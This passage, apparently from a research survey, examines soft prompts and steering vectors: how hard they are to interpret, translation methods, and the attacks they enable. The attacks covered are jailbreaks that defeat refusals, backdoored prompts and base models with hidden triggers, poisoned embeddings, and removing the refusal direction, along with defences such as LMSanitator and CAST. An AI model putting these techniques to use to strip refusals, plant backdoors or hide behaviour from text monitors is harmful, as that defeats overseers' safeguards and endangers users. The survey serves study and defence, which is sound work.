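Soft-prompt vectors have the same length as token embeddings and enter the model at the same place, which makes them look easier to read. But soft prompts are less restricted than written prompts. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) examines whether parts of a network can produce any output, given a suitable continuous input. According to Nikolaou and colleagues' summary, the building blocks of modern models almost always can. Written prompts lack this freedom because they can reach only a discrete set of points.

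The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the nearest token, meaning the one whose embedding has the highest dot product with it, but very different vectors can have the same nearest token. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). A vector's dot products with A and B are its first and second coordinates, so (0.9, 0.2) and (3, 2.9) both read as A, as does every other vector in the half of the plane where the first coordinate is larger. A model that uses the second coordinate may still behave very differently on those two vectors. In a real model, a trainer has thousands of coordinates to adjust without changing the nearest token.

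Khashabi and colleagues tested how well a soft prompt can perform a task when its nearest tokens must spell out an unrelated text. They used five classification tasks and 62 unrelated texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text. For each combination of task and text, they trained a soft prompt for GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) under this constraint. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length without it.

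| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained | Overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective text | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

On four of the tasks, the overlap was at least 94% and accuracy fell by no more than 2%. An overlap of 94% usually means that one word is wrong. On the remaining task, the overlap was lower and accuracy fell slightly more, possibly because effective prompts for it are hard to train. Khashabi and colleagues call the effect prompt waywardness. It was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts. Prompts of only four vectors that kept their accuracy had an overlap below 60%.

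Khashabi and colleagues therefore warn that a soft prompt could translate into harmless-looking text that has no connection to what the prompt does. They used simple tasks and an old model, GPT-2, but these were enough to show that a trainer can choose the text almost freely.

Soft prompts trained without any intent to hide something are not much easier to read this way. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that a useful reading should be faithful, so that the text has the same effect as the vectors, and scrutable, so that a person can understand it. According to them, nearest-token text usually meets neither requirement. It is gibberish, and putting it in front of the input loses all the performance the soft prompt had gained. They also tried rewarding readability during an automatic search for written prompts. With five-token prompts for judging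 film reviews, accuracy fell from 81% to 71%, and the more "readable" prompts were still strings of unrelated computing terms.

Soft prompts can also carry skills that are hard to convey in written instructions. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts of 256 vectors to give a model the skills that another copy of it had gained from reinforcement learning. The prompts recovered at least 90% of the improvement in 22 of 23 tests in mathematics, programming and computer tasks. In 15 of them, the model with the soft prompt did at least as well as the other copy.

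For one mathematics prompt, the researchers could describe the effect in words. It mainly made the model check its intermediate results. The prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two copies' distributions of answers, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, while written instructions to do the same closed at most 2.1%. The accurate description was a very poor replacement for the prompt in this case, although better wording might do more.

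*Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes a search for written prompts that steer a model while appearing unrelated to the task. Some of these prompts usually lowered the model's accuracy more than a direct instruction to pick the most incorrect answer. So even if an auditor found a text that induced the same behaviour as an injected state, reading it might not reveal what that behaviour was.

### Asking the model, and training a translator

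A better approach is to use the model itself as the interpreter, since it evidently responds to the soft prompt. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) does this with a method named InSPEcT. The method runs the model on the soft prompt and records the activations. It then gives the model a written list of task descriptions that ends in placeholder tokens, and replaces the placeholders' activations with the recorded ones. If the model has processed the soft prompt as a kind of task description, it should continue the list by describing that task.

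Soft prompts could often be translated into text descriptions in two Llama models, with seven and eight billion parameters. The best descriptions named every category that the soft prompt distinguished. Descriptions improved as the prompts got better at their tasks, so a weak prompt is hard to read. Ramati and colleagues left out one of their five tasks because both accuracy and readability were low.

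InSPEcT could also reveal unwanted biases in soft prompts. The researchers trained soft prompts on a dataset in which certain words are misleadingly associated with certain answers. When the model's description of a prompt included such a word, the model tended to be biased towards the associated answer. When the description included no such word, the model showed no bias on average.

How well a model can describe a soft prompt depends on how it is asked. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a small model learned to add or multiply lists of numbers through ten soft vectors. It produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts when asked about the vectors alone, but often described the task exactly when asked about them in the kind of context in which they had been trained. An auditor who does not know what inputs a soft prompt was made for may not know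 how to ask about it.

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a model specifically to translate soft prompts into text. They collected many small tasks, trained a soft prompt for each, and then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to describe the task from the soft prompt's vectors. For classification, they generated 5,500 tasks with five categories each and kept a tenth for testing.

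They scored these translations by recall, the share of correct categories that the translation names, and F1, which also penalises extra ones. For a prompt that sorted sentences by musical instrument, the translator named all five correct instruments, plus harp, cello and banjo. Recall is 5/5 = 1, precision is 5/8 = 0.625, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.77. Across the test tasks, recall averaged 0.80 and F1 averaged 0.68. InSPEcT scored zero on both, even after a search for its best settings, although it had done reasonably well on most of the tasks that Ramati and colleagues used.

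A second translator handled more varied tasks, such as summarising and answering questions. Here Kongsomjit and colleagues also used each translation as a prompt and compared the model's output with the correct answers:

| What the model received | Share of the soft prompt's performance kept |
|---|---|
| The soft prompt | 100% |
| The trained translator's text | 32% |
| InSPEcT's text | 13% |

Only part of the loss comes from the translator. Its texts performed nearly as well as the original written task descriptions, and a quarter of them did as well or better. Most of what the soft prompt added was apparently missing from the original descriptions too. Kongsomjit and colleagues make the related point that their translator learned to state what a task is, not how the soft prompt gets the model to do it.

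The 32% figure is also somewhat optimistic for auditing, because the researchers generated ten translations of each soft prompt and kept the one that worked best on the task's training examples. An auditor with an unfamiliar soft prompt would not have those examples, though running the model with the prompt could produce substitutes.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, build such a comparison into the translation. They study lists of numbers written by a model with a hidden instruction, such as to love cats. In their method, SALVE, they train a soft prompt on the lists and ask the model to put it into words. They then build the text sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best predict the lists. If s* is the hidden instruction, the average prediction error of a text t is a constant plus D(s*, t), which measures how much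 the model's predictions under t differ from those under s*. Under ideal conditions, the true instruction therefore gives the lowest error.

SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The best of eight other methods did so in 7 of 20, and the other seven never did. When the source model's preference came from steering instead of a written instruction, SALVE could still recover that preference, but less reliably. For a steered source model, there may be no written instruction that brings D to zero.

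The translators of Kongsomjit and colleagues learned from harmless soft prompts, each trained openly for one task. That leaves several cases untested:

- a prompt that does a useful task and also weakens refusals
- a prompt that slightly favours one brand
- a prompt whose second behaviour appears only with a rare trigger
- a prompt trained specifically to produce an innocent translation

Khashabi and colleagues showed that a trainer can choose what text a soft prompt yields when each of its vectors is mapped to the nearest token, with little loss in task performance. It is unknown whether a trainer can also control the text produced by a trained translator.

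The translators can also produce fluent but wrong translations without anyone intending it. Given a soft prompt for grading film reviews, the general translator described a task of sorting sentences into invitations, calls to repost a tweet, and other information. An auditor could catch an error that large by running the model with the translation and then with the soft prompt, and comparing the answers. A small hidden addition to the soft prompt would be harder to catch this way, because even correct translations of harmless prompts usually lose much of the original performance.

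## Attacks and backdoors carried by soft prompts

The soft prompts described so far mostly did harmless tasks, and their trainers were open about what those tasks were. Researchers have also trained soft prompts to cause harm, and they use similar names for three different problems. A soft prompt may override a model's safety training whenever it is present. It may work normally until a trigger appears in the text. Or someone may train a soft prompt in good faith on a downloaded base model that is itself flawed.

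| Problem | Who must be malicious or compromised | What a text monitor can still read |
|---|---|---|
| A soft prompt that overrides refusals | Whoever controls the vectors entering the model, such as the person running it or the supplier of a tampered model package | The harmful request and the harmful answer |
| A soft prompt with a hidden trigger | Whoever trained the soft prompt | The trigger and the answer |
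| A backdoored base model under an honest soft prompt | Whoever published the base model | The trigger and the answer |

### Soft prompts that override refusals

In a recent version of this attack, described in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) shift the embeddings of the harmful request itself instead of adding vectors to the prompt. The shifts are so small that mapping each embedding to its nearest token returns the request word for word. They tested four open-weight chat models with three to seven billion parameters, and counted an attack as successful only if two other language models, each reading the full answer, both judged it harmful. On AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, the attack succeeded between 72% and 79% of the time, depending on the model. On 320 requests from another set, HarmBench, it succeeded between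 37.5% and 50% of the time, and for 36% of the requests it failed on all four models.

The prompts in such a log are plain harmful requests, which a good input classifier should flag, and the harmful answers are just as readable. The log lacks only the reason a model that normally refuses these requests answered them. Well-intentioned operators could create the same gap. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) explores changing a prompt's embeddings as a defence, and points out that these changes can steer the output without altering the text a person reads.

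Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) showed in *Soft Prompt Threats* that a few trained vectors can defeat refusals. They froze the model's weights and placed between one and twenty vectors after each harmful request. They tested the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Vicuna, Llama Guard and Mistral. Only Llama 2 and Vicuna were ordinary chatbots. Llama Guard is a safety classifier, and the Mistral version was a base model, so the Mistral result shows little about overcoming safety training.

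Their main measure was a cumulative success rate. It counts a request as a success if at least one of about 20 answers, collected while the vectors were still in training, contains no refusal phrase. The rate was close to 100% in almost every test and lowest, at 89.4%, for Llama 2 with a single vector. This is a generous measure. If each answer independently had only a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 answers would be

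1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

The cumulative rate is a fairly good measure of how likely someone running a model at home is to succeed, because they can keep trying. It is less informative when an operator has unknowingly loaded a soft prompt, because each customer may ask only once.

One soft prompt can work for many requests. When Schwinn and colleagues trained a single set of vectors on a quarter of the requests and tested it on the rest, cumulative success was between 97.7% and 100%. The final version of the vectors alone had success rates of 67% to 98%.

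The paper also compares soft prompts with fine-tuning, a common way to remove a model's safety training. On Llama 2, a short fine-tuning run had a success rate of 88.8%, while a soft prompt reached 93.6% with less memory and without any examples of harmful answers. A longer fine-tuning run might have closed the gap. For an auditor, the more important difference is that fine-tuning changes the weights, which anyone can compare with the original release, while a soft prompt leaves them unchanged.

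Later tests of the 2024 attack found lower success rates when they judged the content of the answers. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, explain that the attack trains only for an agreeable opening, and the model often fails to continue in the same way. The results for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model show the difference:

| Test of the 2024 attack on Llama 2 | What counted as success | Success rate |
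|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues | No refusal phrase in at least one of about 20 answers | 89% to 100% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Automatic classifiers judged the full answer harmful | 74% |
| Li and colleagues | Two language models both judged the full answer harmful | 49% |

The three teams used different sets of requests and different numbers of attempts, so stricter judging probably explains only part of the decline. The effect of judging is clearest within one experiment. On the smaller Llama 3.2, Li and colleagues found no refusal phrase in 83% of the answers obtained with the 2024 attack, but the judges considered only 18% harmful. Searching for refusal phrases can also underestimate success, because a harmful answer may contain a phrase from the refusal list. For Li and colleagues' own attack on Qwen3, the search gave a success rate of 39%, while the judges gave 73%.

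The new attack did better than the old one on every model, but it could make up to four attempts per request, which the old one apparently could not. All the experiments on refusals in this section used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Lester and colleagues found that larger models need shorter soft prompts, which gives no reason to expect larger models to resist better, though they may.

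### Altered embeddings in a downloaded model

An operator can also introduce altered vectors unknowingly by downloading a model from a public platform. Yuan and colleagues consider a package with the original weights and some added code. When a customer's prompt matches a harmful request on the attacker's list, the code changes certain embeddings before the model processes them, but the logged prompt stays the same. Across six open-weight models and 150 harmful requests, the attack success rate averaged 96.4%.

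That figure is the share of requests for which the attacker eventually found a change that worked. Finding one took 42 attempts on average, ranging from about 8 for Vicuna to 167 for Gemma, the most resistant of the six models. The models would presumably still refuse a harmful request that is not on the list.

*Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (2025) suggests that poisoned embeddings could also get past text moderation. They may get past a filter that checks only for strange strings in the prompt, but a filter that evaluates the customer's request or the model's answer still receives the harmful text.

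In an earlier attack, the altered vector was in the model file itself. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker downloads an open-weight model, replaces the embeddings of one or more tokens with trained vectors, and uploads the result as a convenient copy. The copy behaves exactly like the original unless the chosen tokens appear in the text. Many people use copies uploaded by other users. The original Llama 2 chat model had about 1.4 million downloads in March 2024, and one user's compressed version had nearly 250,000.

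When they did appear, the outcomes depended on what the attacker had trained the vectors for:

- Vicuna produced a fixed false sentence in 999 of 1,000 tests.
- Llama 2 answered in the style of a pirate in 99 of 100.
- Vicuna refused only 4 of 100 harmful questions.
- Mistral repeated its confidential system prompt exactly in 98 of 100.

Yang and colleagues also propose benign uses, such as a token with which writers could mark text that a model should not use.

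They describe the model's weights as unchanged because they count the embedding table separately. Here the table counts as part of the weights, so this is a weight backdoor with a written trigger, and a comparison with the official release would reveal the changed rows. Compression makes that comparison harder because it changes nearly all the numbers in the file. In Yuan and colleagues' version, the weights would match the official release because the code changes the vectors only while the model runs. This version is therefore an injected state, and an auditor would have to examine the code.

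### Facts that a model was supposed to forget

Developers sometimes try to remove private or copyrighted material from a finished model through further training, called unlearning. Schwinn and colleagues used soft prompts to test whether the material was gone. One model they tested was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The ordinary Llama 2 correctly answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books, and the unlearned version answered 3.6%. With the best soft prompt, the unlearned version gave a correct answer at least once for 30.9% of the questions.

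The soft prompt accounts for only part of the 30.9%, which includes answers that the researchers read from the model's intermediate layers. The best result from its normal output was 25.5%. Asking the unlearned model each question 100 times without a soft prompt, using more random sampling, recovered nearly as much, with at least one correct answer for 27.8% of the questions. Soft prompts had a clearer effect on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, where they raised the overlap between the model's best answers and the correct ones from below 0.3 to about 0.5, out of a maximum of 1.

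Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, added a control that the earlier study lacked. They used soft prompts to elicit the TOFU answers from three groups of models: those that had learned the invented facts, those that had then unlearned them by one of seven methods, and those that had never seen them. Each group needed about three soft-prompt vectors on average, so the answers must have come at least partly from the vectors.

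Random text provides an even stronger test, because no model could have memorised it in advance. A single vector was enough to make a model produce 150 random characters, and ten vectors produced more than 400. A vector has ample room for this. The characters came from a set of 94, so 150 of them contain

150 × log₂ 94 ≈ 980 bits

which is far less than the 65,536 bits in a vector with 4,096 entries.

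This objection applies most directly to audits that train the soft prompt on the answer they hope to find, as Chen and colleagues did. Schwinn and colleagues trained theirs only towards an agreeable opening that did not contain the answer, so it is not obvious how their vectors could have supplied it. Even so, an auditor needs to try the same method on a model that never had the information. The result also matters for leak investigations, because a secret that a model reveals while running with an unknown soft prompt may have been in the soft prompt and never in the model.

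### Soft prompts with a hidden trigger

A supplier can train a soft prompt that does its advertised job and also contains a backdoor. Adapters from third parties pose the same problem, and *LoRA-Patch* (2026) tests a defence against five backdoor attacks on them. In one of these attacks, whenever a certain topic comes up, the model acts as if its prompt contained a hidden instruction. Early backdoors mostly caused wrong labels, but according to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), newer ones can make a model generate fixed sentences or text with a chosen sentiment.

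The experiments on soft prompts are older and mostly about classification. *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) imagines a customer who gives a service provider a small set of examples and pays it to train a prompt. A malicious provider returns a prompt that classifies texts correctly unless they contain a trigger, in which case they get a label the provider has chosen. The attack was tested on five classification tasks, with two ways of training prompts for RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model. Accuracy on ordinary texts was between 85% and 92%, and the trigger produced the chosen label between 89% and 99% of the time.

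Cai and colleagues' training formula covers the language model's weights as well as the prompt, so it is unclear how much of this backdoor was in the soft prompt. A customer who moved only the prompt to a clean copy of RoBERTa might have left some of the backdoor behind.

Yao, Lou and Qin (2023), in *POISONPROMPT*, avoided this ambiguity by freezing the language model. Their threat model is a marketplace where companies buy prompts from specialists. They trained backdoored prompts for BERT, RoBERTa and the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on six classification tasks, and compared soft prompts with automatically generated written ones. The trigger worked at least 97% of the time in every test of soft prompts. The backdoors lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by less than 10%, and by less for soft prompts than for written ones.

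In MNLI, one of the tasks, the goal is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With LLaMA, the trigger worked 100% of the time for both kinds of soft prompt and 93.2% of the time for the written prompt. Ordinary accuracy differed more, at 86% or higher for the soft prompts but only 47% for the written one. A buyer would probably reject a written prompt this inaccurate, while the backdoored soft prompts were good enough to use.

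A buyer is unlikely to find the trigger by testing. If the trigger occurs by chance in one of every 100,000 ordinary messages, a test on 10,000 messages has less than a 10% chance of including it. If the prompt is 90% accurate, the test also produces about 1,000 ordinary mistakes, so one caused by the trigger would be easy to overlook.

When someone uses the backdoor, the log contains both the trigger and the wrong label. A single label such as "not spam" looks normal, so a monitor has to know the right answer to notice the error. If the operator later collects the spam that got through, a rare word that keeps appearing in it could expose the trigger. A backdoor that made a chatbot give dangerous instructions would be easier to notice because a reader could recognise the answer as harmful.

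Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *LMSanitator*, doubt that the scenario is realistic. They argue that prompt tuning is meant to let people with few resources adapt a large model, and that such people can easily train a prompt themselves instead of downloading one. This argument is convincing for a short prompt that sorts film reviews, but less so for soft prompts that carry skills gained through reinforcement learning, like those of Zhang and colleagues. Few users could repeat that training, so most would have a reason to take the prompt from someone else.

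### Backdoors in the base model

A company that trains its own soft prompt on its own data can still deploy a backdoored model, because the base model may already contain a backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens such backdoors by changing the weights, but soft prompt training leaves the base model frozen and so doesn't overwrite them.

Newer attacks can survive fine-tuning too. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) presents one that kept 99% to 100% of its effect in the main tests. In another test, on a small Qwen model, its success rate fell to 67% when fine-tuning updated all the weights and included no data from the original task. When fine-tuning froze some parameters, the backdoor persisted completely.

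Wei and colleagues' study is still the main one on this problem for soft prompts. In their example, an attacker publishes a backdoored model and advertises it as good at detecting spam. A company downloads it, trains a soft prompt, and deploys the filter. The attacker does not need to know the company's data or soft prompt, and only has to send test messages to find which trigger gets spam through.

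This works because the attacker ties each trigger to an output vector chosen in advance. If f(x) is the vector that the base model computes for a text x, then adding the trigger t gives

f(x with t) ≈ v_t

for any text x. The company's classifier turns output vectors into labels, so every text with the trigger tends to get the same label, whatever else it contains. The attacker cannot know beforehand which label that will be, and therefore plants several triggers with different vectors.

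Wei and colleagues tested three attacks of this type on four versions of BERT and RoBERTa and six classification tasks, for a total of 72 combinations. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually changed by less than one percentage point. An attack counted as successful on a text if any of six triggers changed its label to a wrong one. The success rate was above 99% in 39 combinations but only 11% in the weakest. The backdoor was more effective with soft prompts at the input (above 99% in 20 of 24 combinations) than with those that had vectors at every layer (19 of 48).

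The defence LMSanitator searches for the attacker's output vectors instead of the trigger words. It adds trainable vectors to the input, much like a soft prompt, and looks for values that move the outputs for many different texts to the same unusual vector. A clean model should not have such a vector. The defender needs about 2,000 ordinary sentences and no information about the attack.

On 960 models, half of them backdoored, the method was right 92.8% of the time. It missed 40 of the 480 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 29 of the 480 clean ones. This would be useful for a company checking one suspicious model, but less so for a public platform. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 13% of the flagged models would be backdoored:

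0.01 × 0.917 / (0.01 × 0.917 + 0.99 × 0.060) ≈ 0.13

In a longer search of 42 backdoored models, LMSanitator found 239 of the 252 planted vectors. It also found 11 of the 12 in two models that other researchers had released publicly.

A company can keep using a backdoored model and check its outputs with a simple activation monitor. If the output for a message is close to one of the vectors found in the search, the software removes words until the match disappears, then classifies what is left. With this monitor, the attack success rate fell below 5% in 50 of the 72 combinations and below 1% in 40, but stayed above 15% in five, with a maximum of 37%. These are best-case results, because Wei and colleagues gave the monitor any planted vectors that the search had missed.

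Like the altered embedding table, this attack is a backdoor in the weights with a written trigger, not an injected state. The soft prompt matters mainly because training it does nothing to remove the backdoor.

The base models in these tests were classifiers that are small by current standards, and it is unclear how well the defence would work on a chatbot. It depends on triggered texts having nearly identical, unusual outputs, but a backdoor that changes the tone of an answer or recommends a brand may not produce these. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined backdoored versions of two chat models with seven billion parameters. Harmful requests with a trigger produced activations similar to those of harmless requests, so a search for unusual activations might miss them. However, words other than the original trigger also activated the backdoors,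 so a tester might not have to guess the exact one.

Other studies have extended the threat beyond text classifiers. *BadBone* (2026) concerns backdoored image models that users adapt with learned visual prompts. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that lets the publisher of a base model extract the private data that others later use to fine-tune it. More rounds of fine-tuning made the extraction more successful. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) studies image models whose backdoor stays inactive until someone fine-tunes them, so a check of the published model could miss the backdoor. It is an open question whether training only a soft prompt would also activate it.

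## Steering vectors as an attack and as an unintended risk

A soft prompt requires training, but a steering vector usually requires only subtraction, so anyone with white-box access can use steering to switch off a model's refusals with little compute. Developers also steer models for harmless purposes, such as setting the tone or output format, and several teams found in 2025 and 2026 that vectors made for these purposes can weaken refusals too.

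### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations after it read each one. They then subtracted the average activations for harmless instructions from those for harmful instructions to get a set of candidate vectors. For each model, they kept the candidate that best controlled refusals on other prompts while changing little else.

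Adding this vector made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction had the opposite effect. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, removal changes each activation x to

x′ = x − (r · x) r

The dot product r · x measures how far x points along r. With r = (1, 0), removing this component changes the activation (3, 4) to (0, 4) and (5, −2) to (0, −2). This is steering with the strength adjusted for each activation so that nothing is left along r.

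The example also suggests why one vector can affect so many requests. A request for malware and a request for a defamatory article differ in many ways, but whether the model refuses them seems to depend largely on a component they share. Removing that component preserves the differences between the requests, just as it preserved the second entry above, and the model can still interpret and answer them. In the largest model of each family, removal changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic by at most 1.5 percentage points and lowered scores on a test of truthfulness by 1 to 3.5 points.

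Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction raised the attack success rate on 159 harmful requests from 7–9.5% to 78–84% in three Qwen models. In three Llama 2 models, the rate after removal was 61–80%, but only 4–23% when the models received their standard system prompt, which contains safety instructions. Written instructions can therefore restore some protection, at least in some models. The researchers could also make the removal permanent by editing the weights, which cost less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters.

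Written attacks may work through the same direction. In a test of one such attack on one small Qwen model, adding a gibberish string that defeats refusals lowered the component along r to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high.

It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent something like "harm" or "danger". *Minionese* (2026) reports, in its review of later work, that many different directions can control refusal and that one study found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed its refusal, and an activation monitor could detect that representation.

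*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they differ. For example, refusals on safety grounds resemble each other more than they resemble refusals of tasks the model can't do. But steering along any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A single direction is therefore enough to control refusal, even though it doesn't fully describe it.

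### Trojan Activation Attack

*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024), first circulated in 2023, appears to be the earliest study to treat steering as an attack. In its scenario, an attacker who cannot afford to fine-tune a model downloads an open-weight one, adds a steering vector, and offers the result through a web service or a model-sharing platform. The vector then affects the answer to every prompt.

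Wang and Shu made vectors to damage four qualities: truthfulness, avoidance of toxic language, fair treatment of different groups, and refusal of harmful requests. They tested them mainly on the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna:

| Measure | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, steered | Vicuna, before | Vicuna, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers both true and informative | 65.5% | 55.3% | 29.4% | 25.2% |
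| Toxic answers to toxic prompts | 2.7% | 83.0% | 35.3% | 94.4% |
| Average sentiment towards groups (−1 to 1) | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Harmful requests refused | 75.6% | 48.3% | 81.9% | 1.7% |

The attack on truthfulness had a modest effect here, while the attack on toxicity removed almost all protection. The results also depended on the prompt format. With multiple-choice prompts, Vicuna's toxic answers rose only from 12.9% to 20.6%.

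Under a written attack, Llama 2 refused only 16% of harmful requests, fewer than under steering. Against Vicuna, the two methods worked about equally well. Wang and Shu also warn that an answer without a refusal may be useless in practice. When they asked a steered model for a program to compose spam emails, it wrote a poor one. They measured refusal rates by searching for typical refusal phrases, so the rates probably overstate the harm.

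Bias, like a mild preference for a brand, is hard to recognise in a single transcript. Steering widened the gap in sentiment between the best and worst treated of five religions from 0.21 to 0.41 in Llama 2, but narrowed it from 0.35 to 0.20 in Vicuna. The vectors lowered sentiment overall, but these results come from 120 prompts about religion and do not show that an attacker could reliably turn a model against a chosen group.

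### Harmless vectors that weaken refusals

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li and colleagues audited six chat models with roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model towards nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and sent it harmful requests. None of the vectors was meant to affect refusals, but steering Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when the requests also contained a simple written attack.

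The 42% is far from typical. Without a written attack, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points, and the average change for Qwen 14B, over all traits and steering strengths, was 3.3 points. With one of the two written attacks, the average change was 20.6 points. Steering is therefore more often dangerous because it makes a weak written attack much stronger. Ordinary tests may not reveal this, since the steered versions of Qwen 14B that the researchers checked scored within 3.2 points of the original on a broad knowledge test.

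Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested steering vectors for two goals a developer might reasonably have: fewer refusals of harmless requests, and answers in JSON, a structured data format. Their compliance vector reduced Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised the attack success rate on 400 harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector, which has no obvious connection to safety, increased Llama 2 7B's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but also raised the attack success rate from 0% to 11.5%.

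Both vectors also helped an automated attack that rewrites its requests until one works. It succeeded 77% of the time against unsteered Llama 2, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. Two other automated attacks also succeeded more often with the vectors, but these results are less certain. Xiong and colleagues tested them on only 50 requests, so an increase from 10% to 14%, for instance, is two more successes.

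*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that steering in a random direction can also weaken refusals. The first version reported that random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version gives a lower range, 1% to 13%. Random steering is a useful baseline for the other studies. If a JSON vector raises compliance by 5 points and random vectors of the same size do too, the cause may be the disturbance itself rather than anything specific to JSON.

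### Why harmless vectors have this effect

Li and colleagues found that a vector's effect depends on its overlap with the refusal direction, measured by cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones). Attacks succeeded more often with vectors pointing against the refusal direction and less often with vectors pointing along it. At least one of the vectors pointing along it also made the Qwen models refuse more harmless requests.

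A trait's name was a poor predictor of whether its vector would make the models easier to attack. For example, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights generally made them harder to attack. With the written attack that gave the clearest results, overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. Each estimate comes from only nine vectors.

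Overlap with a single direction does not easily explain why random steering vectors would weaken refusals. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed direction typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If random steering still weakens refusals, either other directions matter too or a strong enough disturbance interferes with refusal more generally.

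Xiong and colleagues offer two further explanations. One concerns the first few tokens of the answer. The probability of an answer y to a request x can be split into two parts:

P(y | x) = P(opening | x) × P(rest | x, opening)

A refusal usually begins with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". If safety training mainly affects the opening, a model that starts differently will tend to answer the request. Suppose steering raises the chance of an opening without a refusal from 2% to 40%, and 95% of such openings lead to a harmful answer. The attack success rate then rises from 1.9% to 38%, even if steering changes nothing after the opening.

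The researchers compared the next-token distributions of steered and unsteered models along the same harmful answers. The distributions differed most at the first few tokens, as this explanation predicts. Steering only the opening tokens, or only the later ones, would test this explanation more directly.

The other explanation is that steering reduces the model's safety margin. A simple classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones by computing a score w · h from the activation h. Steering replaces h with h + αv, which changes the score by α(w · v). Suppose a model refuses whenever the score is above 1, and a harmful request scores 1.5. If a steering vector and a written attack each lower the score by 0.3, either one alone leaves the score at 1.2, and the model still refuses. Together they lower it to 0.9, and the model answers. This would explain why steering often does little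 by itself but makes written attacks much more effective.

As evidence, Xiong and colleagues used t-SNE to draw a two-dimensional map of the activations for harmful and harmless requests. Compliance steering moved 61% of the harmful requests to the harmless side, and JSON steering moved 58%. t-SNE distorts distances, so the map is suggestive at best. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that represents a request as less harmful should also be less likely to open with a refusal.

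### Repairing a steering vector

Li and colleagues removed the component of the steering vector that overlaps with the refusal direction, but in most models this reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers may recreate the removed component.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, presented a better repair called CAST. It changes the steering vector v to

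v* = v − (u · v) u

Here u is a direction that the method learns for each vector. Training looks for the u that best preserves refusals of harmful requests, under two limits: the new vector must have nearly the same intended effect as the old one, and it must not cause more refusals of harmless requests than the unsteered model makes. They tested it on vectors for three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness), using plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack. The average attack success rates were:

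| | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector without its refusal component | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vector repaired with CAST | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

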